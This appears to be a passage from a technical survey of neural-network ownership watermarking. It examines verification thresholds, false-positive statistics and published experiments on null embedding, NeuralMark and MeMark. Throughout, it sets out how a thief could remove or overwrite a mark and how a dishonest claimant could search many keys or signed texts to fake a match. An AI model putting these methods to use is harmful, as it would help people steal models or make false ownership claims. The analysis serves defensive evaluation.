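The rest of this argument is inferred from the definition and the published averages. Raw null-embedding accuracy depends more on the difficulty of the task than on the mark. It is 84.1% for CIFAR-10 models and 97.7% for face models, while their survival rates are about 98.2% and 99.9%. The pattern disturbs very few correct answers in either case, and most of the difference in accuracy comes from the CIFAR-10 models' ordinary mistakes rather than from a weaker mark. A judge would learn more from the gap between normal and null-embedding accuracy, or from the survival rate, than from φ_null alone.

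A model whose normal accuracy is 80% or less also fails a fixed threshold of 80%, however well its owner embedded the mark. Such models aren't unusual. Adi and colleagues' unmarked CIFAR-100 classifier reached 74%, and the IBM team's unmarked CIFAR-10 model reached 78.6%. Neither model could have passed this check if its developers had used null embedding and kept the same normal accuracy.

For CIFAR-10, the average margin above the threshold is only about four points. The marked models' scores had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so a somewhat unlucky owner might have a margin of two or three points. With margins this small, the number of test images matters. If the true rate is 84.1% and the judge uses only 100 images, the score will fall to 80% or lower by chance about one time in six. With 1,000 images, this should happen less than one time in a thousand.

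A thief could also use up the margin by making the model slightly less accurate. Li and colleagues assume that no attacker would accept a large loss of accuracy, because the stolen model would then be little use. That assumption is reasonable for the face recogniser, which would have to lose almost 18 points of normal accuracy before the ceiling alone made it fail the check. The average CIFAR-10 model would have to lose less than six points, and some thieves might well accept that to escape an ownership claim.

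Other schemes handle the threshold in different ways. AprilPyone and Kiya count how often a model gives the same answer to a plain image and a transformed one, so the judge doesn't need to know the correct labels. Two matching wrong answers count as agreement, so the agreement rate can exceed normal accuracy. One of their CIFAR-10 models had an agreement rate of 95.87% and a normal accuracy of 92.74%. *NWaaS* (2025) uses one check for the integrity of an authorised model and another for the origin of a suspicious substitute, so a damaged copy need not meet the standard for an intact one. *ComMark* (2025) still uses a fixed threshold, and a defender confirms ownership if the share of marked samples that get the target label exceeds it.

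*Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026), which concerns classifiers that represent data as very long vectors, instead starts from an acceptable risk of error and calculates how many triggers a model must match. A model that guesses among ten classes will match 11 or more of 50 triggers less than 1% of the time, so 11 matches (22%) are enough for a judge who accepts that risk. The calculation depends on knowing how often an unmarked model matches by luck. The definition of null embedding doesn't specify this rate, and someone has to measure it, because an unmarked network may ignore the overwritten corner of an image or may fail completely when it meets a pixel value of 2000.

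### Reading the three accuracies together

A pass or fail result leaves out much of what the judge measured. In the table below, "high" means above 80% and "low" means 80% or less. The table's interpretations are inferred from the definitions, and no one has tested them as separate categories.

| Normal | Null-embedding | True-embedding | Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Pass | The model carries the mark. |
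| High | High | Low | Fail | The model has no mark but ignores that part of the input; or someone has removed the true-embedding half; or the service has changed the extreme values. |
| High | Low | High | Fail | The model has an ordinary backdoor that the inverted pattern sets off; or the extreme values happen to push an unmarked model towards the fixed label. |
| High | Low | Low | Fail | The model doesn't carry this mark. |
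| Low | Low | High | Fail | The model may carry the mark but be damaged, or have a hard task. The survival rate can help to tell. |
| Low | Low | Low | Fail | The model is broken, or the judge has prepared the inputs incorrectly. The result says little about where the model came from. |

Normal accuracy sets a ceiling on null-embedding accuracy, so null-embedding accuracy cannot be high when normal accuracy is low. A judge who gets that combination has made an error or used a different definition.

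Models with low normal accuracy but high true-embedding accuracy need the most care. Suppose two suspect models both score 70% on normal accuracy and 100% on true embedding, but the first scores 69% on null embedding and the second scores 7%. Both fail the 80% rule. Yet the first behaves as a marked model should, because it keeps nearly all of its correct answers when the pattern covers part of the image and always gives the owner's chosen label when the pattern's colours are inverted. The second loses nine-tenths of its correct answers when the pattern is added, so its response to the inverted pattern may be an accident.

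Passing the check also doesn't establish the other parts of an ownership claim. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025), which marks networks that process graphs instead of images, words its test results cautiously, as "Watermark Match Accepted" or "Watermark Match Not Accepted". The paper states that acceptance supports a claim about provenance but doesn't by itself establish legal ownership.

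### When the fixed label no longer exists

Developers often use transfer learning to adapt a trained network to a related task. They keep most of the original "teacher" network, replace its last layer and train the resulting "student" on new data. The student may have a different list of labels. If the owner's fixed label isn't on the new list, the student can't return it, and the judge can't measure true-embedding accuracy.

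Li and colleagues tried this with road signs, using teachers that recognised 43 German signs and students that recognised 17 American ones. They made each student by copying every layer of a teacher except the last, adding a new last layer, and training for 200 epochs (full passes through the training data). In some students they trained only the new layer, and in others they also retrained some or all of the copied layers.

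To recover the mark, the judge replaces the student's last layer with a randomly initialised one of the same size as the teacher's, which restores the missing label. The judge then trains the network on the teacher's original task for three epochs, using images with no pattern on them, and runs the ordinary check. The table gives average accuracies in per cent.

| Layers retrained to make the student | Student's accuracy on American signs | Normal accuracy after recovery | Null-embedding accuracy after recovery | True-embedding accuracy after recovery |
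|---|---|---|---|---|
| New last layer only | 75.7 | 95.8 | 95.5 | 100 |
| Last two layers | 85.1 | 96.0 | 95.7 | 100 |
| All dense layers (those after the filters) | 90.3 | 95.8 | 95.5 | 100 |
| All layers | 93.4 | 95.8 | 92.9 | 100 |

All four averages are well above 80%. The mark seems to have survived mainly in the copied layers, and three epochs were enough to connect it to the restored label. Retraining all the layers weakened the mark a little, and the gap between normal and null-embedding accuracy grew from 0.3 points to 2.9.

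The experiment has no control group, because Li and colleagues ran the recovery only on students of marked teachers. Putting students of unmarked teachers through the same three epochs would show whether the procedure produces a match by itself. I would expect those students to fail to produce a match, because it's hard to see how clean images could teach a network to give one particular label for a pattern it was never trained on. But the test would take little compute, and a court would probably ask for it.

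Recovery also requires far more than a black-box check. The judge must have the student's weights, a copy of the teacher's training data, and some idea of which layers the developer retrained, because the recovery uses the same training method. The training data will normally come from the claimant, and a dishonest claimant could add a few patterned images to it. The judge would then train the mark into the suspect model. Li and colleagues say that an honest third party can audit the process, but the audit would have to cover the training images.

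### Who gets to see the pattern

Li and colleagues designed the basic check for private verification, in which a trusted authority receives the signature and reveals nothing about it. In public verification, the people who run the check may be untrustworthy, and the pattern may leak. A thief who learns the pattern can train the mark away. The pass rule uses the smaller of the two accuracies, so the thief has to lower only one of them. For example, the thief could train the model to label images correctly when the inverted pattern is present, which would remove the true embedding and leave the rest of the mark intact.

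The owner would then have to use one of the spare marks described earlier. Each spare needs its own signed text, and the owner would be wise to make dated commitments to all of them at once, so that a rival can't claim they were invented recently.

A remote check may use up a spare mark even if the judge is discreet. *Ownership Verification of DNN Models Using White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2025) assumes that someone running a stolen model can observe every query and answer, and may block or manipulate some of them. With null embedding, the operator could easily find the mark, because its pixels are the only ones set to 2000 or −2000 and the model's answers to the inverted pattern reveal the fixed label. The operator still couldn't work out the owner's signature or claim the mark as their own, but they would know enough to remove the mark by further training. Zero-knowledge proofs, discussed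 below, are a possible alternative that would let a claimant demonstrate a match without revealing the pattern.

### Whether an online service would accept the test images

The 2019 version of the null-embedding paper notes that neural networks accept pixels with any real value, and reports that values above 1,000 had the desired effect in all the models tested. But a customer of an online service usually has to go through the service's own software, and an ordinary image file can't carry the pattern. Its values run from 0 to 255, so if the software divides them by 255, the file would have to contain 510,000 to get 2,000 into the network. Even if the judge can send raw numbers, the software may reject them or clip them, replacing any value outside the permitted range with the nearest permitted value.

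Clipping would do serious damage to the check. In the toy network described earlier, the inverted pattern added 400 to one unit's sum. After clipping to the range from 0 to 1, it adds only

(−0.1 × 0) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.1.

If a service clips extreme pixel values, the owner's pattern becomes a small patch of black and white pixels like those in an ordinary photograph. The model would probably stop returning the fixed label, while null-embedding accuracy would stay high because such a small patch is easy to ignore. The judge would then record a failure even though the model carries the mark. In a related case, *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* sensibly records an unavailable service as an interface failure rather than as zero matches. Clipping is harder to notice because the service still returns a label for every image.

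An operator could also reject out-of-range values to avoid detection. This would block every null-embedding check without affecting ordinary customers, because photographs never contain such values. A similar difficulty arises in the speech task, where Li and colleagues place the block on a spectrogram, a grid of sound frequencies over time that software computes from the recording. A judge who can upload only a recording cannot directly set 36 cells of that grid to extreme values.

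AprilPyone and Kiya's method avoids the problem by keeping pixel values within the normal range. It divides the image into small blocks and uses a secret key to decide which values in each block to invert, so that 200 becomes 55, for example. The result looks strange but is a valid image that a judge can upload like any other. But the best agreement rate came from 2 × 2 blocks, for which the key has only 12 bits, so anyone with access to the model could try all 4,096 possible keys. Blocks of 4 × 4 pixels raise the key to 48 bits, with a slightly lower agreement rate of 94.20%.

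Null embedding is a black-box method because the judge needs only inputs and outputs, but the inputs must reach the network unchanged. The judge therefore needs either an interface that accepts raw numbers or a copy of the model to run locally. If the operator supplies the copy, it may not be the model used by the online service, so the judge should also send a few hundred ordinary images to both and compare the answers.

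## How often an unmarked model passes the check

A judge who sees a suspect model pass the check needs to know how often an unmarked model would pass too. Li and colleagues generated 1,000 random marks for each of their six tasks and looked for them in the ten unmarked models they had trained for that task. No model passed any check, so they report a false-positive rate of 0%.

### What zero passes can show

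The true rate could still be above zero. Suppose that a random mark passes with probability q and that the tries are independent. The probability that all n tries fail is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no passes:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n.

If none of 1,000 random marks passes the check, the 95% upper confidence bound on the pass rate is 0.3%. If the true rate were one in 400, about 8% of such experiments would still find no passes.

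Li and colleagues don't make clear whether they tried each mark on one model or on all ten. If they used all ten, they ran 10,000 checks per task, and the bound would fall to 0.03% if the checks were independent. They aren't, because the ten models share their training data, layers and settings. Trying more marks on them gives more information about those ten networks but very little about one that a competitor builds differently. If one network in five had some quirk of training that made it pass the check easily, ten networks chosen at random would all lack the quirk about 11% of the time, however many marks anyone tried on them. If none of the ten has such a quirk, the 95% upper bound on the share of networks that do is 26%.

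A judge can avoid most of this problem by generating 999 random marks and testing them on the suspect model along with the claimant's. If the claimant's mark came from the same random procedure and has no connection with the model, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000. The chance that it alone scores highest is then at most one in 1,000, however unusual the network is. At the speed Li and colleagues report for checks with 1,000 images, the whole test would take less than 20 minutes. The test doesn't help if the claimant picked the mark after trying others on the model, a problem discussed below.

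In an early 2020 draft by Li and colleagues, the verdicts were the same at any threshold from 50% to 80%, which suggests that failing models weren't narrowly missing the threshold.

### The Delft experiments

Altınay and colleagues at Delft University of Technology trained each kind of model five times and checked only the null half of the mark. The table shows the models' average verification accuracy in per cent, ± the standard deviation.

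| Dataset | Unmarked models | Models marked with a square pattern | Recommended threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.14 ± 1.26 | 96.67 ± 1.78 | 90 |
| MNIST | 95.15 ± 4.37 | 99.60 ± 0.52 | 99 |

On CIFAR-10, the null test works very well on its own. The unmarked models score little better than guessing, and almost any threshold between their scores and those of the marked models would separate the two groups.

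The check works badly on MNIST. An unmarked digit classifier would usually pass the 80% threshold that Li and colleagues use, so Altınay and colleagues raise it to 99%, which is still less than one standard deviation above the average score of unmarked models. If the scores followed a bell curve, which is only a rough approximation this close to 100%, about a fifth of unmarked models would pass at 99% and about an eighth of marked ones would fail.

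Li and colleagues added true embedding to prevent false positives, but Altınay and colleagues left it out, writing that the null test works "with almost no false positives". Neither group gives a false-positive rate for null embedding alone or directly compares it with the dual version on unmarked models. There is a good case for dropping true embedding for CIFAR-10, at least if the concern is chance matches, but the Delft figures are evidence for keeping it for digits.

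Some of the disagreement may come from how the two groups prepared their images. Li and colleagues' networks receive values of ±2000 alongside ordinary pixels between 0 and 1. Altınay's poster on the Delft project, *Improving Classification Accuracy in Piracy-Resistant DNN Watermarking*, describes setting the coloured cells to ±2000 before normalising the images. If normalising meant the usual division by 255, the network received values of about ±7.8. A digit classifier could plausibly keep working with a patch of that strength, especially where it covers blank margin.

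Li and colleagues got a very different result on their own digit models with the full-strength patch. When they tried random marks on MNIST models that already carried a different mark, null-embedding accuracy averaged 10.2%, about the level of guessing. The comparison isn't exact, because these models were marked, but the 85-point gap is hard to explain without the scaling. If scaling is the cause, a single step in preparing the data can determine whether passing the null test is evidence of a mark.

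The two groups also measured different things, since the Delft verification images probably came from the training set, as explained earlier. But that difference doesn't explain the result on digits, because the unmarked models also classified 99.42% of held-out digits correctly.

The Delft study was mainly a test of other arrangements of the 36 coloured cells: scattered at random, along the top and left edges, in a circle, and in a triangle. On CIFAR-10, normal accuracy was 83.01% with the circle, 82.79% with the triangle, 82.44% with the square, and 82.91% without a mark. With five runs of each, differences this small could be partly luck. Verification accuracy was 99.50% for the edge pattern and 99.44% for the triangle, but only 66.48% for scattered cells.

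However, Altınay and colleagues give only one figure per dataset for unmarked models, without breaking it down by pattern shape. A separate figure would be most useful for the edge pattern. They chose the edges because the pixels there rarely contain part of the object, which is also a reason to expect an unmarked model to still answer correctly when a pattern covers the edges.

A threshold that works for one scheme can also fail for another. *LineageMark* (2026), which proposes marks for several contributors to one model, reports 200 trials of invalid keys across four models. At the same threshold of 0.75, the earlier scheme ELLMark produced 176 false acceptances and the new scheme produced one. If the trials were independent, one false acceptance in 200 is still compatible with a true rate as high as about 2.4%.

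### Why two opposite tests help

An unmarked network can respond to an extreme patch in two simple ways. It may ignore the patch and classify the rest of the picture, which passes the null test. But it will then ignore the inverted patch too, so it still labels a frog "frog" and fails the true test. Or the patch may outweigh the rest of the picture, so that the network gives every picture the same label. If that happens to be the mark's fixed label, the network passes the true test, but it fails the null test because it no longer distinguishes frogs from trucks.

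Li and colleagues' appendix has good evidence of the second response. Before one of their piracy experiments, they tried 50 random marks on each of ten marked models per task. The table gives averages and standard deviations in per cent, with the appendix's swapped headings corrected.

| Task | Null-embedding accuracy | True-embedding accuracy | Smaller of the two for each mark |
|---|---|---|---|
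| Handwritten digits | 10.2 ± 0.9 | 6.9 ± 25.2 | 0.7 ± 2.5 |
| Faces | 1.3 ± 8.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Traffic signs | 6.7 ± 15.8 | 3.1 ± 17.0 | 0.2 ± 0.8 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 10.1 ± 0.4 | 11.0 ± 31.3 | 1.1 ± 3.2 |
| Spoken digits | 10.3 ± 1.9 | 9.0 ± 28.6 | 0.9 ± 2.9 |
| Physical activity | 29.7 ± 5.1 | 17.9 ± 38.1 | 5.6 ± 11.9 |

The very large standard deviations for true embedding can be explained by marks scoring either 100% or zero. If 11% of marks score 100% and the rest score zero, the average is 11% and the standard deviation is 31.3%, exactly as in the CIFAR-10 row. The patch evidently determined the model's output, and for about one mark in nine that output matched the mark's target label.

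A judge using true embedding alone would therefore have accepted about one random mark in nine on these CIFAR-10 models. The null test rejects those marks because a model that gives every picture the same label is right only about a tenth of the time, which is why the average in the last column is so low. The traffic-sign models sometimes respond in the opposite way. Their null-embedding accuracy varies so much that a few marks must have left many correct answers intact, yet the combined score averages only 0.2%.

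These models already carried another mark, and Li and colleagues don't publish the same breakdown for unmarked ones. The mechanism should be similar, though.

Responses that pass one test tend to fail the other, so the joint false-positive rate should be lower than the product of the two individual rates. It still isn't zero, because an unmarked network could by accident contain a unit like the toy one described earlier, which is inactive for one arrangement of white and black and very active for the reverse.

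But one unit isn't enough. The first layer of the digit model has 32 filters, each 5 × 5 pixels, and a filter overlaps a 6 × 6 block in 100 different positions, which gives 3,200 sums. Most of them are enormous, and each changes sign when the pattern is inverted. For an unmarked model to pass, the sums for the original pattern would have to do almost no harm, while those for the inverted pattern would all have to push towards the fixed label. An owner can train a model to behave this way, but it would be a remarkable coincidence in an unmarked one.

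### When many images count as one trial

The all-or-nothing results also undermine a common way of calculating false-positive rates. *DeepTracer* (2025), for example, treats the answers to n watermark images as n independent trials, each with some probability of producing the target label, and concludes that a false match has a negligible probability. If the trials were independent for true embedding with ten labels, the chance of 80 or more matches in 100 would be less than 10⁻⁶⁰. The measured rate on CIFAR-10 was about one in nine. All the images carried the same patch and the judge checked each for the same label, so 100 images amounted to little more than one trial. DeepTracer uses different trigger images, and the effect may be weaker there, but independence still needs to be measured.

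*Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* reports 36,000 checks per dataset using keys unrelated to the model. With ten classes and a threshold of 14 matches out of 50, the independence calculation predicts about ten false passes per dataset. The checks produced about five on handwritten digits and 15 on pictures of clothing, which is close enough to support the calculation for that scheme.

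Another solution is to randomize the key. Adi and colleagues gave each trigger image its own random label. If the owner draws each label separately from ten equally likely ones, an unrelated model has an independent 10% chance of matching each label. This holds however the model classifies the images, even if it gives them all the same label.

### From one random key to ten million

*MeMark* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) uses random bits in the same way. It marks spiking neural networks, whose units build up an internal value over time and emit a pulse when it reaches a threshold. The owner chooses a secret input, 64 random pairs of a unit and a moment, and a random bit for each pair. The owner then trains the network so that, on the secret input, each chosen unit's value at the chosen moment is above the threshold if the bit is 1 and below it if the bit is 0. A judge with access to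 the network's internals reads the 64 bits and accepts the key if at least 51 match.

Riaño and colleagues set the threshold at 51 matching bits because the best match was 50 when they tested 6,005 keys on models that didn't carry them. All 20 genuine keys passed, with between 55 and 62 matches. They then tried 30,000 new random keys on the 20 marked models and one unmarked model, and none passed on any of them. They sensibly count this as 30,000 trials rather than 630,000, because they tested each key on all 21 related models. The 95% upper bound on the rate at which random keys pass is therefore 3/30,000, or 0.01%.

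The exact probability for one random key and one unrelated model is the chance of getting at least 51 heads in 64 fair coin flips:

P = Σₖ₌₅₁⁶⁴ C(64, k) / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 9.4 × 10⁻⁷.

Here C(64, k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits match. The probability is slightly less than one in a million. At that rate, Riaño and colleagues should have expected about 0.6 passes from all their combinations of random keys and models, so finding none was unsurprising. Their experiment supports the calculation but is too small to confirm a rate that low.

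A one-in-a-million chance of a false match is good protection against coincidence, but that figure applies only to a key chosen without consulting the model. A dishonest claimant who has a copy of the model can try ten million random keys, expect about nine to pass, and show the judge one of those without mentioning the others. The judge can't tell from the 51 matching bits how many keys the claimant tried.

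This search also takes little compute, because the claimant can run one secret input through the network, save the internal values, and draw millions of combinations of positions and bits from the saved file. A 256-token input produces about 1.77 million internal values in Riaño and colleagues' largest model.

A claimant who can choose the whole key can make an unmarked model pass without relying on chance. On a smaller model with 32-bit keys, Riaño and colleagues first tried a random key, which matched 13 bits. Optimising only the secret input raised this to 18. When they also chose the positions and bits after inspecting the network, all 32 matched, with no change to the model's weights. They therefore require a dated commitment to the key before the model's release, as discussed below.

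Registering many keys in advance raises the chance that an unmarked model will pass the check with at least one of them. With a million random keys, that chance is about 61% for any given later model. A judge should therefore ask how many keys the claimant registered and multiply the false-positive probability for one key by that number to get a conservative estimate.

### Searching through signatures

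Null embedding gives a dishonest claimant less freedom because the pattern, its position and the fixed label all come from hashing a signature. A claimant who found a pattern that happens to work on the model would have to reverse SHA-256 to get a signed text that produces it, and nobody knows how to do that. The hash prevents the kind of fitting that gave Riaño and colleagues 32 matches out of 32.

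Deriving the mark from a signed text doesn't prevent trial and error, because the claimant writes the text, which consists of an identifier and a timestamp. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so one name allows that many texts for a single year, and adding a middle initial allows as many again. The claimant can sign each text with their own private key, compute the mark and test it on the model until one passes. The judge will then find a valid signature, a correctly derived mark and a matching model.

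Li and colleagues argue that a third party could not realistically claim an embedded watermark, because they would have to find an input that collides with the owner's hash. That argument applies only to the owner's particular mark. A claimant searching an unmarked model can use any mark that passes. The expected number of attempts is therefore 1/q, where q is the share of possible marks that the model satisfies by accident, and a stronger hash function wouldn't change q.

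The published experiment is weak evidence about whether such a search would succeed. If q were one in 4,000, even 10,000 independent checks would find no passes about 8% of the time. Yet a claimant would succeed after 4,000 attempts on average, which would take a little over an hour at the speed Li and colleagues report. If q were one in a billion, the same search would take one machine about 35 years, although a claimant could speed it up considerably by dropping each mark after the first few images failed. The low combined scores in the table above suggest that q is very small for most of the tasks, and for some models it may be zero, but Li and colleagues don't report a search that would settle this.

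The search is easier without true embedding. Under the rough bell-curve estimate for the Delft digit models, about one mark in five would pass at the 99% threshold. If the variation in results comes from the marks rather than from differences between the five trained models, a claimant would need to sign only about five texts to find one that passes.

The physical-activity task has such small inputs that it allows only 39,424 patterns, not counting the fixed label. Anyone can read off that label from the model's answers to the inverted pattern. At 0.78 seconds per pattern, a claimant could test them all in under nine hours. A judge could do the same and learn exactly how many marks the suspect model passes, which would be much better evidence than a bound from a thousand random tries.

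## Experiments on removing a mark or adding a second one

False-positive rates describe models that nobody has tampered with. A thief who suspects a stolen model is marked can try to remove the mark, or train in a second one to dispute ownership. Li and colleagues tested both attacks, starting with piracy attacks, which add a second mark, on two trigger schemes from 2018.

### Second marks in the 2018 schemes

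Li and colleagues rebuilt two schemes, Adi and colleagues', which uses abstract images, and the IBM team's, which stamps a word on photographs. They gave the attacker the marked model and 5,000 of its original training images. The attacker then trained the model on a second mark of the same kind, either 100 other abstract images or the word "HELLO" in place of the owner's "TEXT". The training ran for ten epochs, or one for the face models. The table gives averages in per cent, including normal accuracy before and after the attack.

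| Task | Abstract images: normal accuracy | Owner's mark after | Thief's mark | Stamped word: normal accuracy | Owner's mark after | Thief's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.5 → 97.4 | 48.8 | 93 | 98.6 → 98.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Faces | 98.4 → 95.4 | 53.3 | 98 | 98.4 → 98.1 | 83.2 | 100 |
| Traffic signs | 96.0 → 95.7 | 98.0 | 98 | 96.1 → 96.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 84.7 → 84.0 | 98.2 | 98 | 86.0 → 85.6 | 100 | 100 |

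The thief successfully embedded a mark in every case, and normal accuracy fell by at most three points. On digits and faces, the models stopped giving the owner's labels for about half of the trigger set, but they still matched far more of those labels than an unmarked model would by chance.

Adi and colleagues expected that a judge could tell the two marks apart because further training should wear away the thief's mark first. Li and colleagues repeated that test and found the opposite. After ten more epochs of fine-tuning on three of the tasks, the thief's marks still scored 82% on average and the owner's only 57%, so a judge who relied on that rule would have given the model to the thief.

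### The same attack on null embedding

For each of their six tasks, Li and colleagues then took ten models with null-embedded marks and tried to add 50 different pirate marks to each, for a total of 500 attacks per task. The attacker had 5,000 training images, or 2,000 samples for the speech and activity tasks. The table shows averages and standard deviations in per cent. The score for a mark is the smaller of its null-embedding and true-embedding accuracies.

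| Task | Normal accuracy before | Normal accuracy after | Owner's mark after | Thief's mark after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.4 | 21.2 ± 27.3 | 2.8 ± 9.0 | 11.9 ± 27.6 |
| Faces | 97.8 | 19.0 ± 22.7 | 1.6 ± 10.9 | 5.2 ± 17.9 |
| Traffic signs | 96.1 | 11.2 ± 28.0 | 6.8 ± 24.1 | 7.0 ± 24.0 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 85.6 | 24.4 ± 26.9 | 6.8 ± 20.1 | 13.5 ± 25.5 |
| Spoken digits | 97.9 | 34.5 ± 35.1 | 10.3 ± 25.4 | 27.8 ± 38.9 |
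| Physical activity | 87.7 | 35.5 ± 31.1 | 12.2 ± 23.3 | 25.2 ± 33.8 |

The typical attack destroyed the owner's mark but also ruined the model, leaving the thief with, for example, a face recogniser that is right 19% of the time. Running the attack for 100 epochs improved normal accuracy and the thief's mark only slightly, and for some tasks not visibly.

Li and colleagues also tracked the damage during training on digits. Normal accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing, within the first few batches of training images. Even with all the training data, repairing the model and establishing the new mark took about a million batches, the tenfold increase mentioned earlier. With 1% of the data, a million batches recovered only about half the accuracy.

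Li and colleagues conclude that an attacker "cannot" add a mark without breaking the model, but their results suggest that a few attacks worked. On traffic signs, the thief's marks scored an average of 7.0% with a standard deviation of 24.0, so the average squared score was 7.0² + 24.0² = 625. If no mark had scored above 80%, that average could not have exceeded 80 × 7.0 = 560, so some marks must have passed the 80% threshold. The smallest share consistent with these figures is about 3%, or 15 of the 500 attacks, and the figures for spoken digits give much the same result.

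A mark can pass only if the model's normal accuracy is also above 80%, so in those cases the thief had a working model with a valid second mark. Each attempt on traffic signs used about 1% as much training as the original model, and a thief can sign another text and try again. This inference depends on the published standard deviations, and the table they come from has visible errors. For example, it gives the same true-embedding averages for the owner's marks and the thief's in all six tasks. The paper does not report the individual results, which would confirm or refute the inference.

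As suggested earlier, the models may break because of huge weight updates rather than a conflict between the two marks. A footnote in the paper gives results for very small learning rates, which keep each update small. On digits, the model kept a normal accuracy of 91% to 95% and the owner's mark stayed at 85% to 94%, while the thief's mark reached only 13% to 19%. Large updates therefore seem to account for much of the damage, but avoiding them didn't allow the thief to embed a second mark. Li and colleagues report this for two learning rates on one task, so it is only weak evidence about what a patient thief could do.

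In all of these attacks, the thief uses null embedding too. A thief could instead add a hundred mislabelled abstract pictures, and there is no obvious reason why these would conflict with the owner's pattern. Li and colleagues didn't test this. A judge could refuse to consider marks from other schemes, but then the protection against piracy would depend partly on the judge's rules, not only on the model.

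### NeuralMark and overwriting

An owner can try to keep a thief's mark from damaging their own instead of trying to keep it out. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, AAAI 2026) describes a white-box scheme for this called NeuralMark. NeuralMark builds on Uchida and colleagues' method, in which the owner trains a string of bits into the weights and reads it out with a secret matrix.

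In NeuralMark, the owner hashes the secret matrix to get 256 bits. Those bits are the message, and they also select the weights that carry it. The owner lines the bits up against the list of weights, repeating them to cover the whole list, and keeps only the weights matched with a 1. The owner then filters the kept weights the same way, for four rounds in all.

Yao and colleagues illustrate this with 16 weights, an owner's string of 1010 and a thief's string of 0110. After one round, each party has eight weights, four of which they share. After two rounds, the owner has weights 1, 5, 9 and 13, and the thief has 3, 6, 11 and 14, so they share none. In a real layer, four rounds leave each party with about one-sixteenth of the weights, so by chance only about 6% of the owner's weights should also be among the thief's. The scheme averages groups of the selected weights and trains the message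 into those averages.

A judge accepts the mark if at least 227 of the 256 bits match. The probability of this happening by chance is below 2⁻¹²⁸. The hash also makes it hard to invent a key for a model without altering the model, an attack discussed below.

Yao and colleagues tested overwriting by retraining a marked CIFAR-100 model on CIFAR-10 while embedding a thief's mark in the same layer. The retraining ran for 100 epochs, half as many as the owner's original training. The table compares NeuralMark with Uchida and colleagues' scheme, with accuracies and matching bits in per cent.

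| Thief's learning rate, as a multiple of the lowest tested | NeuralMark: normal accuracy | NeuralMark: owner's bits that match | Uchida's scheme: normal accuracy | Uchida's scheme: owner's bits that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.65 | 100 | 93.30 | 100 |
| 5 | 91.76 | 99.60 | 92.17 | 73.04 |
| 10 | 91.58 | 92.18 | 91.79 | 62.10 |
| 100 | 75.20 | 50.78 | 79.68 | 47.26 |

Half the bits match by chance, so a match rate near 50% means the mark is almost gone. A thief could nearly erase Uchida's mark this way while losing 1.5 points of accuracy. Both schemes look equally secure at the lowest learning rate, so a robustness test at a single mild setting is weak evidence that a mark is hard to remove.

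NeuralMark does much better at the middle settings. All the owner's bits still matched at the lowest learning rate, even when the thief weighted their own mark 1,000 times as heavily as the owner had. But at ten times that learning rate, the owner's mark passed by only nine bits. Yao and colleagues tested no rate between that and a hundred times the lowest, where the mark was gone and the model had lost 18 points of accuracy. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how accurate the model still is when the mark first fails, which a thief would want to know.

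The thief's mark was also fully readable after every attack, so NeuralMark prevents overwriting but not piracy. Yao and colleagues argue that the owner can still win the dispute by producing the original model, which contains only the owner's mark, whereas every version the thief has also contains the owner's mark. This argument is sensible if the owner kept the original file, but it doesn't help if the thief trains a substitute on the model's answers and marks that, because the substitute would contain only the thief's mark. Yao and colleagues don't consider this kind of attack, known as model extraction.

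### Fine-tuning, pruning and backdoor detectors

A mark has to survive routine fine-tuning and pruning, even when nobody is trying to remove it. Li and colleagues fine-tuned ten null-embedded models per task for 50 epochs, updating every layer at the original learning rate. This did not degrade the mark or normal accuracy.

They also pruned the models by increasing amounts and found no level at which the mark failed while the model remained usable. They attribute this to the link between null-embedding accuracy and normal accuracy, but normal accuracy only sets an upper limit on null-embedding accuracy, so the mark's survival is an experimental result and doesn't follow from the definition. When they pruned up to 70% of one layer and then fine-tuned for ten epochs, both accuracies fell and then recovered.

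The true-embedding half of the mark is a backdoor, so a thief might look for it with backdoor detectors. In tests, two of these, Neural Cleanse and ABS, did not reveal whether a model was marked. Neural Cleanse searches for a small change to images that sends them all to one label, and flags a model if its anomaly score exceeds 2. Marked models had average scores between 0.9 and 1.8, usually no higher than those of unmarked models. Li and colleagues then extended the search to extreme pixel values. This version flagged 6 of 60 marked models and 11 of 60 unmarked ones, and it identified the wrong label for the marked models it flagged. ABS found no backdoor in ten marked CIFAR-10 models.

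Yao and colleagues' 2025 preprint on NeuralMark shows that a mark's survival can depend on the kind of fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned whole models at the lowest learning rate in the table above, every bit of NeuralMark's message survived in all eight tests, and Uchida's scheme kept 92% to 100% of its bits. When they retrained only the marked layer and the final layer, Uchida's scheme kept 70% of its bits in the worst case, but that model's accuracy was about 50% instead of 72%.

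All the attacks on null embedding described so far come from the team that designed it. The broader studies below tested other schemes, so they provide no independent evidence about whether null embedding can withstand an attacker.

### Eleven schemes against the same attacks

Designers usually choose the attacks for testing their own schemes, so they can easily overlook a weakness. In *SoK*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) ran the same set of attacks on eleven published schemes, including those of Adi, Uchida and the IBM team. They used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models and let both the owner and the attacker choose the settings that served them best. An attack succeeded if the mark fell below its detection threshold and the model lost no more than five percentage points of normal accuracy.

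None of the eleven schemes withstood every attack. On CIFAR-10, an attacker could remove any of the marks while lowering the model's accuracy by less than one point. On ImageNet, the drop was at most two points for ten of the schemes and three for the other. No single attack removed every mark on ImageNet, but a combination of two attacks removed all eleven on both datasets.

These removals were thorough because Lukas and colleagues set the thresholds not far above the scores of unmarked models. For Adi and colleagues' scheme on CIFAR-10, the threshold was about 15% of the trigger labels, so an attack had to erase nearly the whole mark. Null embedding's threshold is 80%, so a thief would have to do much less damage to get below it. Lukas and colleagues included null embedding in their classification of schemes but did not test it.

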